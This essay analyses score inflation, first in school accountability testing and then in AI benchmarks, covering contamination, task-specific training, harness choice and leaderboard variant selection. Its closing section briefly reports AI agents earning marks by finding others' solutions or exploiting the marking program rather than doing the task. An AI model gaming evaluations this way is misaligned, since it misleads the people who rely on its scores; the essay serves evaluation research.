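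Reallocation is sometimes what officials want from a test. If ninth-graders do badly on simple equations, their teachers should spend more time teaching them. If that time comes from history lessons, pupils learn less history, but their mathematics scores still reflect how much mathematics they know. The scores become misleading when teachers take the time from geometry because the mathematics test seldom includes it. Schools can also reallocate staff, and some studies have found principals moving their best teachers into the grades that take the important tests.

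A little coaching can make scores more accurate. Children who have never filled in a machine-marked answer sheet may lose points on an arithmetic test because the format is unfamiliar, and a few minutes' practice fixes that. But most coaching either wastes time or inflates scores. A manual from Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, advised pupils to eliminate wrong answers because this is often easier than finding the right one, but this helps only when the right answer is among the choices given. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes a preparation book that told pupils to memorise common sets of whole numbers that fit Pythagoras's theorem, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who knows only these sets can find the missing side of many right-angled triangles in tests, but not of one whose shorter sides are 4 and 6, because the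 length of its longest side isn't a whole number.

When teachers shift time to the tested topics, their pupils know those topics as well as their answers suggest, and the error is assuming that they know the other topics equally well. Coached pupils may know even the tested topics less well than their answers suggest.

### Four topics out of ten

Suppose eighth-grade mathematics consists of ten equally important topics, and the state test covers the same four every year. At first, pupils can answer 60 per cent of the possible questions on every topic, so they average 60 on the test and 60 across the domain. Their teachers then move time from the six untested topics to the four tested ones. Two years later, pupils can answer 75 per cent of the questions on the tested topics and 50 per cent on the others. The test average is now 75, but the domain average is

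(4 × 75 + 6 × 50) / 10 = 60.

The state announces a gain of 15 points, but its pupils' mathematics has not improved overall. If the untested topics had fallen to 45, the domain average would have dropped to 57 while the test average still rose by 15. The domain average stays level only if pupils gain 1.5 points on each tested topic for every point they lose on each untested one.

Scores can be inflated even when performance on untested topics doesn't fall. If teachers had found the extra time outside mathematics and the untested topics had stayed at 60, the domain average would have risen to 66. Pupils would have been better off, but the test would still have overstated their progress by 9 points.

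Koretz and his colleagues describe the problem using two sets of weights. A topic's test weight is how strongly the test score responds to it, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. In the example, every topic has an inference weight of 0.10, while the test weights are 0.25 for the tested topics and zero for the rest. If wᵢ is the test weight of topic i, vᵢ its inference weight and dᵢ the change in pupils' performance on it, then

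inflation = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) dᵢ.

With the original figures, the formula gives 4 × 0.15 × 15 + 6 × (−0.10) × (−10) = 9 + 6 = 15. Nine points arise because the test gives too much weight to the improvement, and six because it gives none to the decline. The formula also covers coaching. A question's format affects the score but has an inference weight of zero, so any points pupils gain by learning to exploit it are inflation.

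### Why alignment is not enough

In his 2005 report on alignment, Koretz rejected many officials' belief that aligning tests with state standards would keep test preparation from inflating scores. The officials reasoned that if the test follows the standards and teachers follow the test, then teaching to the test just means teaching the standards. Koretz later called alignment "just reallocation by another name".

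Koretz imagines a magazine publisher who wants to hire student interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words of moderate difficulty, such as "feckless" and "disparage". Someone teaches every applicant the 40 words on the way in. Now suppose the publisher had also issued a standard, a list of 5,000 words that every intern should know, and had taken all 40 from it. Both the test and the lesson would then be perfectly aligned with the standard. An applicant who knows 3,000 of the listed words would normally get about 24 of the 40 right. The lesson teaches this applicant the other 16, which raises the score from 60 to 100 per cent but the share of the list that the applicant knows only from 60 to 60.3 per cent.

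Kentucky's legislature tried alignment by requiring the state test to reflect the NAEP frameworks. Most of the test's questions were open-ended tasks rather than multiple choice. Even so, Koretz reports that in the programme's first two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP.

Standards also cover less than most people want to learn from a score. Koretz gives the example of an employer in the Virginia suburbs of Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia at a time when each has its own mathematics standards. The employer expects them all to know the same mathematics. A test that covered every Virginia standard could still mislead this employer if Virginia's teachers had dropped everything outside the standards.

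### Why strong rewards draw effort away

Testing specialists warned of this problem long before No Child Left Behind. Koretz quotes E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised achievement tests, who wrote in 1951 that what a widely used test measures "tends in itself to become the real objective of instruction". In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general account of the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, using teachers as one of their examples.

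In their model, an employer wants an employee to do several tasks but can't observe effort directly. The employer sees only measures of the results, which depend partly on luck, and some tasks may have no usable measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus a set rate for each measure. The employee dislikes risk and divides effort among the tasks to get the most pay for the least trouble. The important assumption is that tasks can compete, meaning that working harder on one makes further work on another more burdensome, as it does when both have to fit into the same school day.

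A simplified version shows what follows. Let t be a teacher's effort on tested material and u the effort on untested material. The teacher gets satisfaction m from each unit of either, and a reward b for each unit of t. The teacher chooses t and u to maximise

m(t + u) + bt − ½t² − ½u² − γtu,

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the two compete. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs, so m + b = t + γu and m = u + γt. Solving these gives

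t = m/(1 + γ) + b/(1 − γ²) and u = m/(1 + γ) − γb/(1 − γ²).

With m = 3, γ = 0.5 and no reward, tested and untested effort are each 2 units. A reward of 1.5 raises tested effort to 4 and lowers untested effort to 1. A reward of 3 raises tested effort to 6 and lowers untested effort to 0. Total effort rises from 4 to 6, so a visitor would see the teacher working harder and scores rising.

Holmström and Milgrom's main result is that when tasks compete for a worker's effort and the employer can't measure an important one, the best reward on the measured task is smaller than it would be if that were the only task. In some cases it is zero, and the employer does better to pay a fixed wage and rely on the satisfaction people take in their work. Private firms seem to have learned this by experience. A VoxEU column on American school accountability calls it ironic that reformers wanted "business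 practices" in schools while economists were trying to explain why firms rarely tie pay to objective performance measures.

The result depends on γ being positive. If tested and untested skills support each other, so that drilling fractions makes algebra easier to teach later, rewarding one can increase effort on both. The math gains on NAEP after No Child Left Behind suggest that this sometimes happens, or at least that the extra effort outweighed what it displaced. The model describes when rewards backfire, but finding out how often schools meet those conditions requires data.

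### Questions that teachers can see coming

Teachers can reallocate time or coach only if they know roughly what the next test will contain. *The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) compared New York's and Massachusetts's mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008 with each state's standards to see how predictable the tests were. Massachusetts tested 90 per cent of its eighth-grade standards at least once in the three years, but New York tested only 58 per cent. New York pupils whose teacher skipped the other 42 per cent would not have directly lost any points.

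States tested some standards far more than others. Koretz points to two standards in New York's eighth-grade algebra. The state tested one, on the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines, six times in four years. It never tested the other, on representing the same numerical information in arithmetic, algebra and graphs, although the curriculum document did not rank one above the other. On the Massachusetts tenth-grade mathematics test, a single standard consistently accounted for at least 15 per cent of the points.

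The questions on a given standard could be predictable too. New York expected eighth-graders to apply percentages to taxes, discounts, interest and tips, and its tests included 12 questions on this in five years. Eleven gave a starting amount and a percentage, and asked for either their product or the new total after adding or subtracting it. The other asked for a percentage change. None asked for the starting amount, such as the original price of a coat that sells for $60 after a 25 per cent reduction, so students could practise the two usual types without discovering that they didn't understand percentages.

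Some questions were close to copies of earlier ones. Education Week printed a question from New York's 2008 test about 1,804 library books and one from 2007 about a town of 3,908 people. Both gave the number in words and asked for it in figures. In both, the wrong answers left out the zero or put it in the wrong place, and the right answer was the third choice.

In seventh grade, four of the five questions on scientific notation listed four numbers written as multiples of powers of ten and asked for the largest. Pupils could answer these by picking the number with the highest raised figure or, in a tie, the one with the larger figure in front, without knowing that the raised figure is an exponent. This trick wouldn't work on a question that asked how many times larger 4 × 10⁵ is than 2 × 10³.

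So far, the evidence shows only that teachers could have used patterns in the tests to prepare pupils. New York made the patterns easy to notice by releasing every question after a single use, and schools widely used old questions for practice. In *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak looked for signs of this in pupils' answers to mathematics and English tests in three states. They found that a few standards typically accounted for a large share of the points, while others were never tested. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

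This pattern could arise because teachers concentrated on the standards that kept coming back, but also because test-makers kept returning to skills that pupils find easier. A separate study cited by Koretz gives some support to the first explanation. In it, people generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions with similar content presented less similarly. New York's record also fits that explanation. Its eighth-grade test covered little more than half the standards, and its scores in that grade and subject pulled away from NAEP scores far faster than in the previous section's other comparisons.

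Test-makers have reasons to keep tests predictable. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing one, parents and teachers protest when an important test contains surprises, and similar questions make it easier to compare results from year to year. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) sees a conflict between measuring pupils' progress and rewarding schools for it, because the consistency that makes trends easy to measure also lets teachers predict what to drill.

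### Pupils near the passing mark

Teachers can also shift effort from one pupil to another. No Child Left Behind judged schools by the share of pupils who reached proficiency, so a school got no credit for a pupil who rose from far below the proficiency cutoff to just below it.

Suppose the passing mark is 60, and each pupil's score varies around an expected value with a standard deviation of 5 points. A teacher has time to raise one pupil's expected score by 4 points. For a pupil expected to score 58, this raises the chance of passing from about 34 to 66 per cent. For a pupil expected to score 40, the chance stays below 0.1 per cent, and a pupil expected to score 80 is almost certain to pass without help. A teacher who cares only about the pass rate will therefore help the pupil expected to score 58.

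In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found that after No Child Left Behind took effect in 2002, reading and mathematics scores in Chicago's schools rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range but not among the weakest. The district's own accountability programme, introduced in 1996, had a similar effect. Standards differed between grades and years, and the results suggested that teachers shifted their attention as the passing mark moved.

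The middle pupils may well have learned everything their scores suggested, so their individual scores need not be inflated. But the pass rate is misleading, because a school that raises it from 50 to 60 per cent seems to have improved for everyone, though its weakest pupils may have gained nothing.

Markers can also distort a pass rate. According to IZA World of Labor's *How manipulating test scores affects school accountability and student achievement*, markers of England's end-of-primary-school tests until 2007 rechecked papers up to three points below a threshold, but not papers just above one, to avoid unfairly denying a child a level. Since corrections could only help pupils, the share above the highest threshold in the 2007 language test was about three percentage points larger than the rest of the score distribution implied. After officials abolished the practice in 2008, the excess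 fell below one percentage point.

### Catching teachers who cheat

Unlike the other responses, cheating leaves traces in the answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, whose Chicago estimate appears in the previous section, looked for two of these traces.

One sign that a teacher has changed pupils' answers is an unusual jump in a class's scores that disappears the next year. Pupils usually keep much of what they learn, so a gain that vanishes suggests the teacher corrected their answer sheets. The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same string of answers on many sheets, so that pupils whose answers otherwise have little in common agree on a block of questions. Or a class may get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can have an innocent explanation, such as an excellent teacher or a topic the class had just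 covered, but the two together are much harder to explain that way.

Chicago then checked the method by retesting some classes with suspicious results and others chosen at random, under conditions that ruled out cheating. IZA World of Labor reports that the suspicious classes scored much lower on the retest, which supported the suspicions about their teachers.

Removing the suspicious classes from the data still leaves the average inaccurate. Teachers are more likely to alter weak pupils' answers than strong pupils', so discarding the altered sheets removes a disproportionate number of weak pupils. Cheating also happens when the stakes are low. Italian primary teachers supervise and mark the national tests themselves. The south of the country outperforms the north on those tests, but the north does better on international ones. IZA World of Labor attributes some of this manipulation to teachers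 not bothering to follow the rules in a system that demands too little of them. Phelps is right to blame lax security in such cases, but even perfect security on test day would not have stopped a New York teacher from practising last year's percentage questions with pupils.

### Why SAT coaching does so little

Professional coaching seems to raise SAT scores only slightly, even though preparation can badly distort a state test and test-preparation companies have advertised large gains. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) used a national survey of more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school. Its estimates varied somewhat with the method of analysis, but all were far below what the major companies claimed. According to *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, the 1999 journal version put the effect on the mathematics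 section, which is scored from 200 to 800, at 13 to 18 points, well under a fifth of a standard deviation.

The companies' figures can be accurate but misleading. Many pupils improve when they take the SAT a second time, coached or not, so not all of a coached pupil's gain is due to the course. Pupils who sign up for coaching also differ from those who don't, for example in family income and ambition, and some of these differences affect scores too. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but families may also choose coaching for reasons that researchers haven't measured.

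In *SAT Coaching*, jefftk cites higher estimates from a 2010 analysis, which found gains of about 30 points from commercial classes and 37 from private tutors, or 0.15 and 0.19 standard deviations. jefftk suspects that those researchers wanted to find a large effect, because it would show how much poorer pupils lose by going without coaching. jefftk also suspects that Powers and Rock's figures might be too low, since the College Board sponsored their survey and has an interest in a test that resists coaching. Even so, the typical effect is modest in all of these estimates.

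*Redux*, by FairTest, an organisation critical of standardised testing, describes a much more successful course. A tutor gave 34 pupils 20 hours of classes and 7 to 12 hours of individual teaching. Their mathematics scores rose by an average of 78 points, against 15 in a comparison group, so he put the effect of coaching at 63 points. He taught few pupils and was evaluating his own course, so this is weak evidence about coaching in general. But it suggests that long, individual teaching may achieve more than an ordinary course, perhaps partly because it teaches some mathematics.

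These small effects, which Phelps's supporters cite against Koretz, are weak evidence about state tests. The SAT studies compare pupils who took a course with pupils who did not, but the second group may have prepared at school or from books. If both groups already know the format, a course adds little, and the comparison misses any advantage they share.

A commercial SAT course also can't focus on predictable content the way a school can. SAT questions change often and draw on reading and mathematical reasoning that pupils build over many years, so no short list of topics accounts for most of the points. A tutor has perhaps 30 hours to affect the result, while a New York teacher who had worked out which standards kept appearing on the state test could rearrange the whole year's lessons around them.

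## How building for a benchmark raises AI scores

Even when a New York teacher rearranged a year's lessons around the state test, the children still learned most things elsewhere. An AI developer chooses nearly everything a model learns and can adjust any of it to suit a benchmark. Scores can then rise because benchmark items got into the training data, the developer trained the model on similar tasks, the model or its harness suits the test's format, the developer published only the best of many attempts, or the model found answers without doing the task. Only some of this is dishonest, and some of it makes models better.

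### Benchmark items in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text, and it can store some passages almost word for word. If one of those passages is a benchmark question with its answer, the model can give the answer even if it could not have worked it out. This is similar to a student seeing a leaked exam paper, although an AI developer can include benchmark questions in the training text by accident.

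Contamination remains common. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that they had not been shown during the test. Base models have gone through only the first, general stage of training, and researchers often build on them believing they are uncontaminated. When Qin and colleagues gave no credit for leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

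Giving no credit for leaked items overcorrects the score. Suppose a model could solve 60 per cent of a benchmark without having seen any of the items, but 10 per cent of the items have leaked and it gets all of those right. It scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64 per cent. With no credit for the leaked items it scores 54 per cent, which is further from 60 than the contaminated score is. Leaving the leaked items out gives 0.54 / 0.90 = 60 per cent, as long as they were about as hard as the rest.

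Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in benchmark items. This search misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded benchmark items. Scores rose even on items from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic amounts, reworded copies raised scores on these unseen items about as much as exact copies did, or more. Training on texts that only resembled the benchmark items had no such effect. Similarly, the pupils in the 1991 district did well on a new form of Test B but not on Test C.

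Outsiders seldom see the training data, so they look for traces of it in a model's answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a check in which researchers hide part of an item, such as an answer option, and ask the model to fill it in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden part correctly far more often for existing benchmarks than for newly written problems. They sometimes guessed correctly for the new problems too, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has memorised the item.

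### Old benchmarks with new items

Researchers can avoid such investigation by re-creating a benchmark with new items to serve as an audit test. The two best-known attempts tested models that developers replaced long ago, but few later studies have been as careful.

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the original sources and had people label them using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could explain about one point of the drop.

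All of the progress on the original ImageNet images carried over to the new ones, even though the drop in scores looks like score inflation. AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, scored 56.5 per cent on the original images and 44.0 on the new ones. One of the best models of 2018 scored 82.9 and 72.2. The improvement was therefore 26.4 points on the original images and 28.2 on the new ones. The calculation that gave 0.35 standard deviations of unexplained gain for the imaginary state gives −1.8 points here.

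Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the old ones. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost the same as on the original test. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop in scores, the latest models should have lost the most, but they tended to lose the least.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did the same for GSM8K, then a standard benchmark of grade-school word problems. Their writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without using a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. The finished test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems.

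The team took care not to make GSM1k harder than GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was perhaps slightly easier. When other people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on GSM1k, and almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorised some of it, though the relationship was loose. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems, even if they have seen the old ones, than that their developers filtered the data better. Mistral's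 largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with inflated scores had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6 per cent and could still solve more than half of the new problems.

*CoEval* (2026) measured how much of a contaminated model's gain is real by training a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model's score rose from 62.5 to 100 per cent on those questions, and from 53 to 74 per cent on fresh questions of the same kind. So 21 points of the 37.5-point gain carried over to fresh questions, and the remaining 16 or so were enough to reverse a ranking. The small model beat GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, by 100 to 84.5 on the memorised questions but lost by 74 to 81 on the fresh ones. There were only 100 fresh questions, so luck may account for part of that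 7-point gap.

### Training on the test task

GSM1k could reveal that a model had memorised GSM8K, but not that it had been trained on half a million similar problems, because that training would raise its scores equally on both tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this kind of training "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The developer uses knowledge of the benchmark to decide what the model should learn, but doesn't need any of the benchmark's items.

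Some developers openly build their models for benchmarks. StableLM 2's developers rewrote part of their training text to look more like question-answering, and Qwen's added examples of instructions and answers to the first stage of training. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did it less directly, by trying different mixtures of training data and comparing the resulting models' benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a program that automates the choice of training data by scoring web documents on their similarity to benchmark examples and keeping the top tenth.

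A careful search for contamination won't reveal any of this. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared wording, near-copies and similar meaning. Such a search can show that a model was never trained on the actual questions, but the model may still have been trained on hundreds like them.

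Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much such practice had contributed to recent progress. They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention these practices. Models trained with more computing power usually score higher, so the researchers fitted an equation that separates this effect from the effect of age:

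A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved enormously, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones improved little, presumably because they had already been trained on plenty of similar material. The original lead was therefore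 weak evidence that developers had learned to get much more out of the same computing power.

The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead by giving copies of the older models some task training. The copies then beat the originals by about as much as the newer models had. When the originals and the copies both received further training, the difference disappeared.

The researchers' best evidence against memorisation comes from ARC, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Researchers normally run these benchmarks by giving a model the question alone and checking which of four answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no lead on either benchmark in this format. But when the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU.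 Leaked questions cannot explain a lead that depends on the question's format. When the researchers removed the listed answers from MMLU, the newer models' lead there became statistically insignificant. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but had not necessarily gained knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider this cheating. People want models that answer questions, and training on ordinary web pages is poor practice for that, so it makes sense to train models on tasks closer to their eventual use. They compare this to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

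The Olympic comparison works better for GSM8K than for MMLU. Anyone gets better at word problems by solving them, so some of the 19 points may be real mathematical skill that the older models lacked until they had the same practice. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, and its multiple-choice format is incidental. Practicing that format is coaching, so readers who took the 7 points to mean greater knowledge were misled. In both cases, the lead was poor evidence that developers had found a generally better way to build models.

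### Giving every model the same preparation

If nobody can detect or prevent training on the test task, evaluators can at least equalise it by giving every model the same task training before the test, a method called train-before-test. This can change the order of models considerably. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8.

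Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, then tested whether the extra training made benchmarks agree more about which models are best. They used 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs on average. With it, the average τ was 0.76, or agreement on 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

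For base models, the new order also matched how well each had predicted ordinary text before the extra training. This suggests that the order already existed, rather than that the extra training created the agreement by making the models more alike. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than many models already in use, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

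The method also needs suitable training material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 per cent depending on which training set they used. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example and then on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers. It answers each question several times, and the training rewards whichever answer came up most often. This could have taught the models those particular questions, so Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

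The researchers applied the method to models specially trained for mathematical reasoning. The developers had reported that these models scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than their base model. After equal preparation, the average lead nearly vanished. One model, trained on worked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage, so the method does not push every model to the same score.

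A company that wants to use a model without further training should still look at the ordinary score, because it will get the developer's preparation along with the model. Train-before-test is more useful to someone who plans to train the model further for a particular job, or wants to know whether a new way of building models is really better. But it is expensive, and evaluators can't reproduce a developer's preparation if it used private data unlike anything they can obtain.

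### When rankings hold although scores do not

Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems takes the ImageNet results as a general lesson: machine-learning benchmarks are better at telling you which model is best than how good it is. Simple arithmetic shows when to expect this. Suppose a benchmark overstates the ability of model 1 by b₁ points and that of model 2 by b₂. If model 1 is really better by d points, it stays ahead as long as

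d > b₂ − b₁.

A model that is truly 3 points better than another still scores 3 points higher if the benchmark overstates both by 10 points, but it scores 1 point lower if the benchmark overstates it by 8 and the other model by 12. On ImageNet, everyone trained on the same images and the new images were harder for every model, so the benchmark had overstated every model's score by nearly the same amount.

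Hardt argues that rankings are less likely to hold from one benchmark to another for language models, partly because developers now train on different, mostly undisclosed data. Some models are therefore much better prepared than others. Schools have the same problem. Across 20 Texas schools, average mathematics scores on two tests were almost unrelated, so the two tests may rank the schools very differently.

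Rankings that combine many benchmarks can also be unstable. Suppose a leaderboard uses average rank, and model A beats model B on two benchmarks but loses on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter and finish behind both A and B on the first two benchmarks, but between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, so B leads with 1.67 to 2 even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but the leaderboard's designers must then decide whether a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another.

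The third difficulty arises when models become as good as the people who mark their answers. Researchers can use other models as markers, but models tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct such biases with a small number of human judgements. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the one marking it, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

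### The format and the harness

Unequal testing conditions can reverse the ranking of models, just as unequal preparation can. A developer that chooses its own harness can design it around its model's strengths.

A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, can depend heavily on the setup used. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79 per cent on the standard setup. Astra was therefore almost 9 points behind Fable on the standard setup, even though its score with the adapted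 setup was 21 points higher than Fable's.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 100 per cent score shows what the model can do with software built to suit it, which is useful to a company that plans to build such software. The 70.3 per cent score is the right one to compare with other models' scores on the standard setup. The 30-point gap shouldn't simply be counted as inflation, because the standard setup may have kept the model from using abilities it has.

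Smaller details, such as the form of an answer and the instructions a model receives, can also affect scores. The software that marked GSM8K took the last number in a model's reply as its answer, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if it was written in an unexpected form. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people check some of these replies and found no major change in their results. They also gave every model the same instructions, and warned that their GSM8K scores might therefore be lower than those developers had published using the instructions that best suited their own models.

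### The best of many variants

A pupil can take the SAT several times and send a college only the best result. Similarly, some AI developers could test many models at once on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. The Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can type in a request, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a rating for each model. Since people keep asking new questions, developers can't memorise a fixed test.

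*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena without publishing the scores of those they rejected. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. During the study period, Google tested 10 and academic laboratories tested none.

Luck alone can then raise the published rating, as with the twenty equally able versions on the 500-task coding benchmark. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, and chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top rating will therefore be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 variants, it will be about 20 points too high. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 15-point lead over another wins only about 52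 per cent of their direct comparisons, but an extra 15 points can move a model up several places when many models have similar ratings.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

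LMArena, which operates the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. The margins did overlap, but this does not answer the criticism, because random error is what lets a developer gain by submitting more than once. LMArena also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that large companies tested more because they built more. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which had models in the Arena.

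The researchers and LMArena disagreed most about the size of the effect. One part of the paper estimates a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while another estimates about 50 points from twenty. LMArena estimated 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and complained that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. If all the variants were equally good, these estimates would imply random errors with standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points. The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation was about 10, so testing ten variants would have gained about 15 points. LMArena's estimate is lower partly because it assumes many votes for each variant.

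Votes cast after release reduce the error. If a variant is chosen based on 2,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more after its release, pooling them all cuts the expected excess from 15 points to between 7 and 8. A rating based only on the new votes would have no such excess. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

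LMArena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. When variants differ in ability, part of the gain is real. If their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the ratings have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. The best-rated of ten variants will be about 22 points above the average, with half of that gap due to ability and half to luck. But an outsider who doesn't know how many variants the developer tried can't make even this rough correction. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first reply ignored this point. He wrote that the policy encourages companies to game the system and hides useful information about how well they are building models.

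Testing many variants also gave developers more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show anything certain about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that the two normally agree closely, with a correlation of 98.6 per cent. But that correlation may not last once developers train for one of them, much as a stable relation broke down for Goodhart's bank economists. The experiment is still good evidence that practice on one kind of test can double a model's score without improving its other abilities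 much.

### Finding an answer without doing the task

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. An agent may be able to earn full marks without doing the work the benchmark is meant to measure, for instance by finding someone else's solution or by satisfying the marking program in an unintended way. A pupil can similarly earn marks by copying a neighbour's answer. Keeping the answers out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the agent gets the answer during the test.

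Cheating in schools is a person's decision, but an AI agent may take a shortcut that its developer never intended, especially if the developer trained it by rewarding results without checking how it reached them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures this tendency by putting optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and recording whether agents take them. When an agent takes such a shortcut, its score is poor evidence of what it could do on a task without one. Evaluators who record each step an agent takes can look for suspicious successes, as Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious patterns on answer sheets.

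### Can AI adapt to a test without human help?

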